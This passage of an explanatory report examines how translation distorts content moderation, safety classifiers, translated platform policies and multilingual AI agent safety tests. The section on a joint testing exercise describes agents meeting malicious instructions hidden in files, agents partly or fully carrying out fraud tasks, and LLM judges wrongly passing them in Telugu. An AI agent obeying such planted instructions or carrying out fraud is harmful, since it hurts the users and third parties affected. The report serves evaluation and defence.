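share of changed labels = u + d

For Igbo answers to Igbo requests, 19 percent of the labels changed from not harmful to harmful, and 9 percent changed from harmful to not harmful. The harm rate therefore rose by only 10 points, although 28 percent of the labels changed.

*Who Pays More for Safety?*, the August 2026 study of how safety training affects helpfulness, contains a similar check on a larger scale. The researchers compared models with versions whose refusal behavior they had removed. GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful in pairs written in Chinese, Korean and Thai. The researchers then translated 2,700 pairs into English with Google's service and had GPT-5-mini judge them again.

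The original models' average win rate fell only slightly, from 0.587 to 0.581, and it changed by no more than 0.016 in any of the three languages. But the correlation between the two judgments of the same pair was only 0.78, so one set of judgments accounts for about 61 percent of the variation in the other. Some of the remaining variation may come from the judge's own inconsistency, which a second judgment of the untranslated pairs would have measured. The study is about helpfulness, where a single wrong term may matter less than in a judgment of harm.

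A team could rely on translated judgments like these to compare how helpful two models are on average in Korean, but not to decide whether to suspend a user's account over one translated message, because an error in a single case has nothing to cancel it out. Even averages need checking in each language, because the Igbo errors did not cancel out.

The retrieval study's main result required no translation or judge, because the researchers used the record of the model's tool calls to count how often it fetched a page. An operator who monitors an AI agent can likewise watch what it does as well as what it writes. A record that the agent deleted a file needs no translation, whatever language the user spoke.

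### Human moderators who read translations

Social media companies have long used human reviewers who rely on translation. *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (2025), a report by the US nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, draws on interviews with company staff, moderators and users. It found that some posts reach reviewers in machine-translated English with no indication of the original language. In other cases, reviewers see the original and have to run it through a translation tool themselves.

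A policy lead at a US company told CDT that the platform's built-in translators were known not to work well in India's regional languages. Companies that employ Tamil speakers do not always assign them the Tamil posts. Another policy lead explained that the company assigns posts without regard to language in order to apply its rules consistently worldwide.

Reviewers who are not told the source language cannot ask a colleague who speaks it, look up a suspicious word, or allow for a translator that is weak in that language. Telling them the language and showing them the original text would take almost no effort.

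In *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, Lien and Vishwanath tested how such translations affect readers. They took four borderline Mandarin posts from a leaked Facebook document, along with the Google translations Facebook had used for moderation. They asked 88 Mandarin speakers in Taiwan and 175 English speakers in the United States whether each post broke rules on hate speech, violence or sexual content.

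| Mandarin post | English that readers saw | The researchers' translation | Who objected more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 猴里屎也 | "Monkey" | "You go die" | Mandarin readers |
| 賊婆 | "Thief" | "Devious woman" | Mandarin readers |
| 死忠粉絲阿 | "Die loyal fans" | "Dead Chung's fans" | English readers |
| 陣頭、衣服脫掉就是流氓! | "When you don't have clothes, you're basically a thug" | A remark calling performers in temple parades hooligans once their clothes come off | No clear difference |

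The first post appears to spell out a curse by sound, beginning with the character for "monkey." A moderator who saw only the English would have had no reason to remove it. The third post has the opposite error, with the English version making a harmless phrase sound like a threat. The phrase, which is the main one in the post, is ordinary Mandarin for "die-hard fans." Even the researchers' own translation differs from this meaning.

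The survey does not prove that translation caused the differences, because the two groups lived in different countries and no English speakers saw an accurate translation for comparison. The researchers also excluded people who objected to two or more of five harmless posts. This removed 36 percent of the English group and 12 percent of the Mandarin group, so the Americans may have taken the survey less seriously. The four posts are better evidence of the kinds of error that reach moderators than of how often those errors occur.

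An accurate translation can also hide a threat. A Swahili specialist told Shahid and colleagues that people used *madoadoa*, "spots," to incite hatred around Kenya's 2007–08 election. In 2022 they used *sipangwi*, "I am not told what to do," from a popular song. A reviewer reading these literal translations would see nothing wrong. Other specialists said that Google Translate recognized outdated forms of Sheng, a Kenyan mixture of Swahili and English, but not current ones.

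Researchers sometimes check a monitor's accuracy against labels based on translated text. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) used GPT-5 to translate model responses into Korean for human annotators to label. The safety classifier Qwen Guard agreed with these labels on all 50 Korean cases, 86 percent of the Bengali and Telugu ones, and 70 percent of the Swahili ones. The low Swahili figure could mean that the classifier was wrong or that the translation misled the annotators.

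### Running both and checking the terms

The third design can recover some of the messages that a mistranslation hides. Suppose the English classifier from the earlier example runs beside a multilingual one that reads the original and catches 70 percent of harmful messages. Each wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless messages, and their errors are independent. Out of 10,000 messages, 100 are harmful:

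| Result | Harmful messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag it | 57 | 25 |
| Only one flags it | 37 | 940 |
| Neither flags it | 6 | 8,935 |

If a person reviews everything that either classifier flags, the monitor can catch 94 of the 100 harmful messages instead of 82. But the number of harmless messages to review almost doubles, from 495 to 965. The gain would be smaller in practice, because two classifiers often miss the same messages, such as those with new slang.

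The reviewer has to read the message in its original language. In about seven of the 37 harmful messages that only one classifier flags, the multilingual classifier detects a term that the translation obscures. A reviewer who sees only the English would probably clear all seven. If a team has too few bilingual reviewers to check all 977 disagreements, it can start with those that contain a critical term.

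A glossary could reduce the number of terms hidden by mistranslation. Neither Bell and colleagues nor Upadhayay and Behzadan tested one in their monitors, so their results do not show how much it would help. If a glossary cut the mistranslation rate in the earlier example from 30 to 3 percent, recall would rise from 69 to 88 percent for messages with the term and from 82 to 89 percent overall. This assumes the translator follows the glossary as reliably with chat messages as the best systems did with test sentences. But users misspell words, mix languages and invent slang, and a glossary search will miss many of these forms.

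A team can measure the glossary's effect on its own monitor by collecting harmful and harmless messages that native speakers wrote with the term, then running them through the monitor with and without the glossary. A hundred harmful messages would usually be enough to detect a rise from 69 to 88 percent in the share flagged.

Software can also search the original message for critical terms before translation. Community groups already maintain lists that could help. CDT mentions one by the Indian organization Tattle, with more than 600 slurs in Indian languages, including common misspellings and mixed-language forms. When the software finds a match, it can send the original to a reviewer even if the translation looks innocent, though a match does not show that the message is harmful. The specialists in Shahid and colleagues' study warned that companies' keyword lists often ignore dialects,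 so speakers of each major dialect should review the list.

The search should run on every message, including those the language detector labels as English. Detectors often mistake Tamil or Swahili for English when users write in Latin letters or mix in English words. A monitor like X-Guard would pass such a message directly to its English safety model, with no translation to check.

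## Translating policies, system prompts and tool descriptions

A mistranslated rule affects every case that a person or model decides under it, and the errors tend to go in the same direction, whereas a mistranslated message usually leads to one wrong decision.

### One wrong reading of "may not"

Suppose an online marketplace has the rule "Users may not offer prescription medicines for sale." "May not" can mean "must not" or "might not." A translation system that uses the second meaning could produce *Es posible que los usuarios no ofrezcan medicamentos con receta* ("It is possible that users do not offer prescription medicines"). The correct version is *Los usuarios no pueden ofrecer medicamentos con receta*.

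The marketplace puts its Spanish rules in the prompt of a language model that labels each listing as allowed or forbidden. A seller offers antibiotics without a prescription. With the correct translation, the model would find that the listing breaks a rule, but the mistranslated sentence is only a prediction about what users might do, so the model allows the listing.

A capable model might still interpret the sentence as the intended ban. Suppose sellers post 200 such listings a week, and the model catches 90 percent of them under the correct rule and 30 percent under the wrong one. The two mistranslated words would then leave 120 more listings up each week, or 1,200 after ten weeks.

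The usual checks could easily miss this. Translating the Spanish back into English may well reproduce the original sentence, "Users may not offer prescription medicines." If the team measures the classifier against labels from reviewers who follow the same Spanish rules, the reviewers may allow the same listings, and the classifier will then look accurate.

The same misreading can also make enforcement too strict. The rule "Moderators may not remove news reports about overdoses" protects those reports. If the translation renders "may not" as "might not", moderators are free to take the reports down.

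The easiest remedy is to revise the English before translating it. Explicit wording such as "Offering prescription medicines for sale is prohibited" leaves a translation system much less room for error.

### One Arabic word in Meta's rules

Meta's rule on the Arabic word *shaheed* shows how one translation can affect many moderation decisions. The word can describe someone who dies prematurely, for example in an accident or a war, and is sometimes a term of honor. Meta said it classed the word as praise because the usual English translation is "martyr," which has positive connotations. It therefore removed posts that used the word for anyone on its list of dangerous individuals. The company estimated that *shaheed* accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

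In March 2024 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds but which operates independently, found the blanket ban unnecessary and disproportionate. Axios' *Meta's broad-brush ban on Islamic term harmed free speech, board rules* (2024) quotes the board's criticism that Meta had treated "shaheed" "always and only as the equivalent of the English word martyr." Meta dropped the ban that July. According to Jewish Insider's *Meta to end ban of word ‘shaheed’ after year-long review* (2024), the company would allow the word unless a post broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence.

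Meta's policy staff built one English equivalent of the word into the rule, and reviewers who knew its other meanings still had to apply the rule. Translation software did not cause this problem.

### Facebook's and YouTube's public rules in four languages

*Wait, Who's Timothy McVeigh?*, by the nonprofits Internews and Localization Lab, is the most detailed review of translated rules. It covered Facebook's and YouTube's public rules as they stood in 2022, including 24 Facebook policies in Amharic, Arabic, Bengali and Hindi, and 22 YouTube policies in Arabic, Bengali and Hindi. YouTube had taken down its Amharic version shortly before the review began.

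Two translators per language compared each policy with the English, rated it from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, such as accuracy, consistency and clarity, and wrote down examples. The organizations published the examples but not the scores, so the review gives no error rate. They had chosen Amharic and Bengali partly because they had heard those translations were very poor, so the sample doesn't represent the platforms' other languages.

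These are some of the errors in Facebook's rules:

| Language | English term | Meaning of the translation | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | "Calls" to violence | Phone calls | Written appeals for violence are allowed, or Facebook listens to calls |
| Arabic | "Redemption," an exception for people who admit to past violence | Salvation | Violence for the sake of salvation is acceptable |
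| Arabic | "Legal," "lawful" | A word with religious connotations | The rule may refer to religious law |
| Amharic | "Migrants" | A slur for outsiders | Facebook tolerates the slur |
| Bengali | "Places of worship" | Hindu places of worship | The ban on violence there does not cover mosques |
| Hindi | "Where," in a rule on kidnapping | If | Posts defending a victim may come down while posts promoting kidnapping stay up |

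The Amharic slur appeared in the sentence that promises migrants protection from hate speech. Politicians had used the same word during Ethiopia's civil conflict while urging people to take up arms.

Inconsistent terms were another problem. The Bengali policy on suicide translated "self-harm" in some places and left it in English in others. YouTube's Arabic rules used the words for "fake" and "false" interchangeably, although a rule on misinformation may depend on the difference. YouTube's Bengali translation also left out numbers and key words such as "report."

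Many of the Amharic errors were easy to notice. The text was so poor that the reviewers relied on the English to understand it, as one of them, Atnafu Brhane, confirmed in a talk transcribed by the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF, 2022). Facebook's Arabic was mostly readable, so an Arabic speaker had less reason to doubt the sentence about phone calls than an Amharic speaker had to doubt almost any sentence.

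Users are most exposed to these errors. Both platforms rely on them to report harmful posts, and someone who thinks only phone calls are banned has no reason to report a written call to violence. Internews did not test this with ordinary users, so the consequences in the table are the reviewers' judgment of what readers might conclude. The reviewers also inferred from the pattern of errors that the companies had used machine translation.

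Public information since then covers the number of translations more than their quality. Facebook had rules in more than 40 languages in September 2021 and in 76 of its 112 interface languages at the time of the review. YouTube had rules in 52 of its 71. Speakers at the forum called this a clear improvement on two years earlier. Internews suspected that YouTube had withdrawn its Amharic rules because of their quality. None of this shows whether either company corrected the terms that the reviewers had criticized.

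### Translated prompts and tools in agent tests

An AI agent depends on written instructions even more than a moderator does, because it also needs the exact names of its tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of agents by AI safety institutes and other official bodies from nine jurisdictions. Most of these had also taken part in the earlier exercise with the Malay "forge" prompt. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

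The teams translated 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. They also machine-translated the system prompts and the evaluation prompts, which tell an LLM judge how to grade. Two unnamed models acted as agents and two others as judges, and human annotators labeled every run.

Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, and it passed by refusing. Others were harmless but led the agent to text containing a malicious instruction, and it passed by not following that instruction. The rest were harmless but vague or risky, and it passed by completing them safely or asking for clarification.

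Depending on the language, the larger agent, Model A, passed between 33 and 57 percent of the tasks, and the smaller one, Model B, passed between 14 and 35 percent. Model A did best in English. Both models did worse in Telugu than in English, Model A by about 25 points and Model B by about 10. Model B did better in French (35 percent) than in English (24 percent).

#### When the task and the tool use different names

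An agent calls a tool by sending the tool's name and parameters, and software usually requires both to match exactly. If a Spanish task tells the agent to send a file to the contact *Banco Central*, but the simulated address book still lists "Central Bank," the agent searches for the Spanish name and finds nothing.

Seah and colleagues report that inconsistent translations sometimes made tools fail. In some cases, a translator had changed a name or parameter in the task but not in the tool. In others, one language team had translated a value that another had left in English.

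Matching translations did not always solve the problem. The Telugu team wrote people's names in Telugu script in both the task and the tool, but the agents sometimes converted them back into English letters, and the search failed. In one Hindi task, an agent that translated the names into English failed, while another that left them in Hindi succeeded. In Mandarin, agents planned in Chinese but sent English parameters to a tool and completed only part of the task.

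Technical failures were much more common in Telugu than in English:

| Outcome | Model A, English | Model A, Telugu | Model B, English | Model B, Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful fraud task only partly carried out | 14% | 36% | 6% | 22% |
| Technical failure in a leakage task | 1% | 14% | 12% | 18% |

The agents are also weaker in Telugu, so translation doesn't account for all of the difference. Even in English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks failed for technical reasons.

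A broken tool can lower an agent's safety score, because failing a harmless task over a mismatched parameter counts as a failure. It can also raise the score if the mismatch stops the agent from carrying out a malicious instruction hidden in a file. The Canadian team suspected something similar in Farsi, where hidden instructions seemed to work less often. It concluded that the agents were less able to follow the instructions rather than more cautious, and expected them to become less safe in Farsi as their skills improved.

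#### How the judges did

The annotators and the judges often disagreed about whether an agent had passed. The table gives the share of runs on which they disagreed, as the language teams reported it. Model C is the larger judge. Model D supports only English, according to its developer.

| Language | Model C, fraud | Model C, leakage | Model D, fraud | Model D, leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12% | 20% | 16% | 34% |
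| French | 10% | 20% | 14% | 34% |
| Korean | 9% | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Hindi | 27% | 25% | 44% | 52% |
| Kiswahili | 30% | 45% | 38% | 45% |
| Mandarin | 34% | 52% | 45% | 65% |

Some of these figures exceed the exercise's overall ranges, which are 15 to 36 percent for Model C and 23 to 41 percent for Model D. The overall figures exclude runs that the annotators could not assess, but the Mandarin team may have counted them, since it mentions such runs as a cause of disagreement.

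In most languages, the judges were more lenient than people. One task required agents to pose as a sales agent and give a customer a payment code. Both agents complied in English and in Telugu. Model D, one of the judges, correctly failed them in English but passed them in Telugu.

The exercise does not show how much of this came from the translated prompts, because Seah and colleagues do not report a comparison with the tasks in Telugu or Hindi and the system and evaluation prompts in English. Each result also comes from a single run, and 2 percentage points equal about three tasks.

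#### What the teams did about it

Native speakers reviewed the machine translations, and the teams agreed on which parts of the code to translate. The teams aimed to follow programmers' habits in each language, so the Farsi, Hindi and Telugu teams left tool and variable names in English and translated only text that a user would realistically write in their language. A translator who changed a name in a task also had to change it in the tool. The teams repaired some tools after test runs but could not fully test every translated function.

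Seah and colleagues recommend detailed translation instructions with examples. The Hindi team suggests accepting near matches between strings, though a live tool that did so could send money to the wrong person. An operator can avoid much of the problem by keeping tool names, parameters and fixed values in the original language and translating only the descriptions. Before testing safety, the operator can run one harmless task per tool in each language, since a tool whose call fails isn't ready for a safety test.

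The Canadian team also tried a small safety classifier, Granite Guardian, as an extra filter. It flagged 99 percent of the Telugu fraud prompts and 96.5 percent of the leakage prompts. The team does not report how many harmless prompts the classifier would have flagged.

### English rules, translated rules or native rules

Meta keeps its detailed instructions for human reviewers in English. The Oversight Board has twice recommended translating them, first into the languages that moderators review and later into Modern Standard Arabic. It argued that Arabic instructions could help moderators recognize when a post containing a slur is acceptable.

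Meta twice declined to translate its instructions for reviewers. In *Post Discussing the Situation in Myanmar While Using Profanity*, Meta answered that all its reviewers are fluent in English and also have lists of local terms. In a later reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures*, it added that the instructions change constantly, so translations could bring "irregular lags and unreliable interpretations."

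That is a reasonable concern, given the quality of Facebook's public translations. But human reviewers still have to translate when the instructions are in English. A moderator who applies an English rule about "calls" to an Arabic post has to translate the term mentally, and two moderators may do so differently. The English rule itself can also contain a bad equivalence, as the *shaheed* rule did.

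Keeping a language model's rules in English is usually the best starting point. Many models can apply an English rule to a Spanish message without translating either text, which removes the risk that a translation system changes the rule. The operator still has to test whether the model interprets Spanish messages correctly. An English system prompt should also state which language to answer in.

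People who have to follow the rules need them in their own language. A translation with a glossary and a bilingual reviewer suits public policies, warnings and contracts. Internews recommends translating the text back into English as part of the review, but this can hide an error when the English is ambiguous, as "may not" is. A stronger test is to collect real Spanish messages, have one group of bilingual reviewers judge them under the English rules and another under the Spanish rules, and look for rules on which the groups differ.

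The same test works with a classifier. If it rejects 90 of 100 medicine listings under the English rule but 30 under the Spanish one, someone should reread the Spanish sentence. The model may instead just be worse at following Spanish instructions, so the team should also try a corrected or reworded Spanish version. If the classifier then rejects close to 90, the original wording was the problem.

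Writing the rules in each language, instead of translating them, works best for examples. Facebook used Timothy McVeigh, the 1995 Oklahoma City bomber, as an example of a dangerous individual, but several of the Internews reviewers did not know who he was. The Hindi rules on hate speech referred to white nationalism but not to caste. A native author would choose better examples, but rules written separately in twelve languages will diverge unless someone compares them regularly.

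A policy owner can combine these approaches. Translators use a glossary to translate the prohibitions and exceptions from a single source text, and local authors write the examples. The company then has one set of rules to keep consistent, and readers get examples they recognize.

### When two versions of a law disagree

The European Union has long faced this problem with its legislation, which it publishes in 24 official languages. Each version is equally authentic, meaning none counts as a translation of another. Lawyers who specialize in language compare the versions before adoption, but they still miss some differences.

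When language versions of a law differ, the EU's Court of Justice compares them and interprets the provision according to its purpose and the rest of the law. It does not automatically follow the majority or the language of the first draft. An early example is *Stauder v City of Ulm* (1969), which concerned a European Community scheme to sell surplus butter cheaply to people on welfare. The German text required a coupon with the buyer's name, while other versions required only a coupon that referred to the person concerned. A German recipient objected to revealing his name to shopkeepers. The court chose the less burdensome reading because it was enough to achieve the scheme's purpose.

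The EU publishes corrections, called corrigenda, in its Official Journal. A correction may apply to a single language and typically gives the old wording beside the new. Two days before the General Data Protection Regulation began to apply in May 2018, the EU published corrections to it that differed between language versions.

In *Skoma-Lux* (2007), the court held that Czech authorities could not enforce an EU regulation against a company before the Official Journal had published it in Czech, even though the company could have found the text in another language.

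A policy owner can borrow several of these practices. Stating the purpose of each rule helps reviewers judge which version is right when two conflict. For example, the statement "This rule prevents people from taking medicines without medical advice" would have exposed the error in the Spanish rule about listings. A public list of corrections, with dates and the old and new wordings, lets users check whether a past decision relied on a faulty text.

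The EU's practice of making every language version equally authoritative is harder for a company to copy, because the EU has courts to settle conflicts, while a moderator or classifier has to decide within seconds. A company is better off naming one governing language, whose text prevails when versions differ, but it should not punish users for following the published translation. For example, if a mistranslation of "call" makes the Arabic rules appear to ban only phone calls, the company can remove a written call to violence under the English rule without suspending the user's account.

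### Keeping translations up to date

A correct translation becomes wrong when the original changes. If the marketplace adds an exception for licensed pharmacies in English on Monday and in Spanish a month later, it treats the same listing differently in the two languages for that month. To avoid this, it can publish both versions together, or mark the Spanish text as out of date and decide cases under the English rule until the new translation is ready.

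The glossary needs a version number tied to the policy. If the policy expands its definition of "medicine" to include supplements, the approved Spanish term may no longer fit, even if the glossary hasn't changed. For each language, the team should record the versions of the policy, glossary and translation system, the reviewer, and the approval date. Renaming a tool requires a similar record, because other tools and tasks may refer to it by its old name.

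People appealing an old decision need to see the policy that applied at the time. When Internews did its review, all four language versions of Facebook's archive of past policies contained only English text, and YouTube had no archive. An Arabic speaker challenging an old decision could not look up the Arabic wording that had applied. If a company records which version of a rule it used for each decision, it can also find the cases affected by an error. In the marketplace example, the company could find the listings that the classifier allowed during those ten weeks and recheck them under the corrected rule.

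Local terms need regular review too. Meta audits its lists of slurs for each region once a year and requires at least 50 examples of a word in use before adding it. Regional staff can propose changes between audits. Slang can change a lot in a year, so a smaller team might check its most important terms every few months.

Even if the policy and glossary stay the same, the team should rerun its test sentences after each update of the translation system. Vendors sometimes update a service without telling customers, so it helps to run the tests on a schedule too. The team should also retest decisions when the classifier or agent model changes, since a new model may interpret the same Spanish rule differently.
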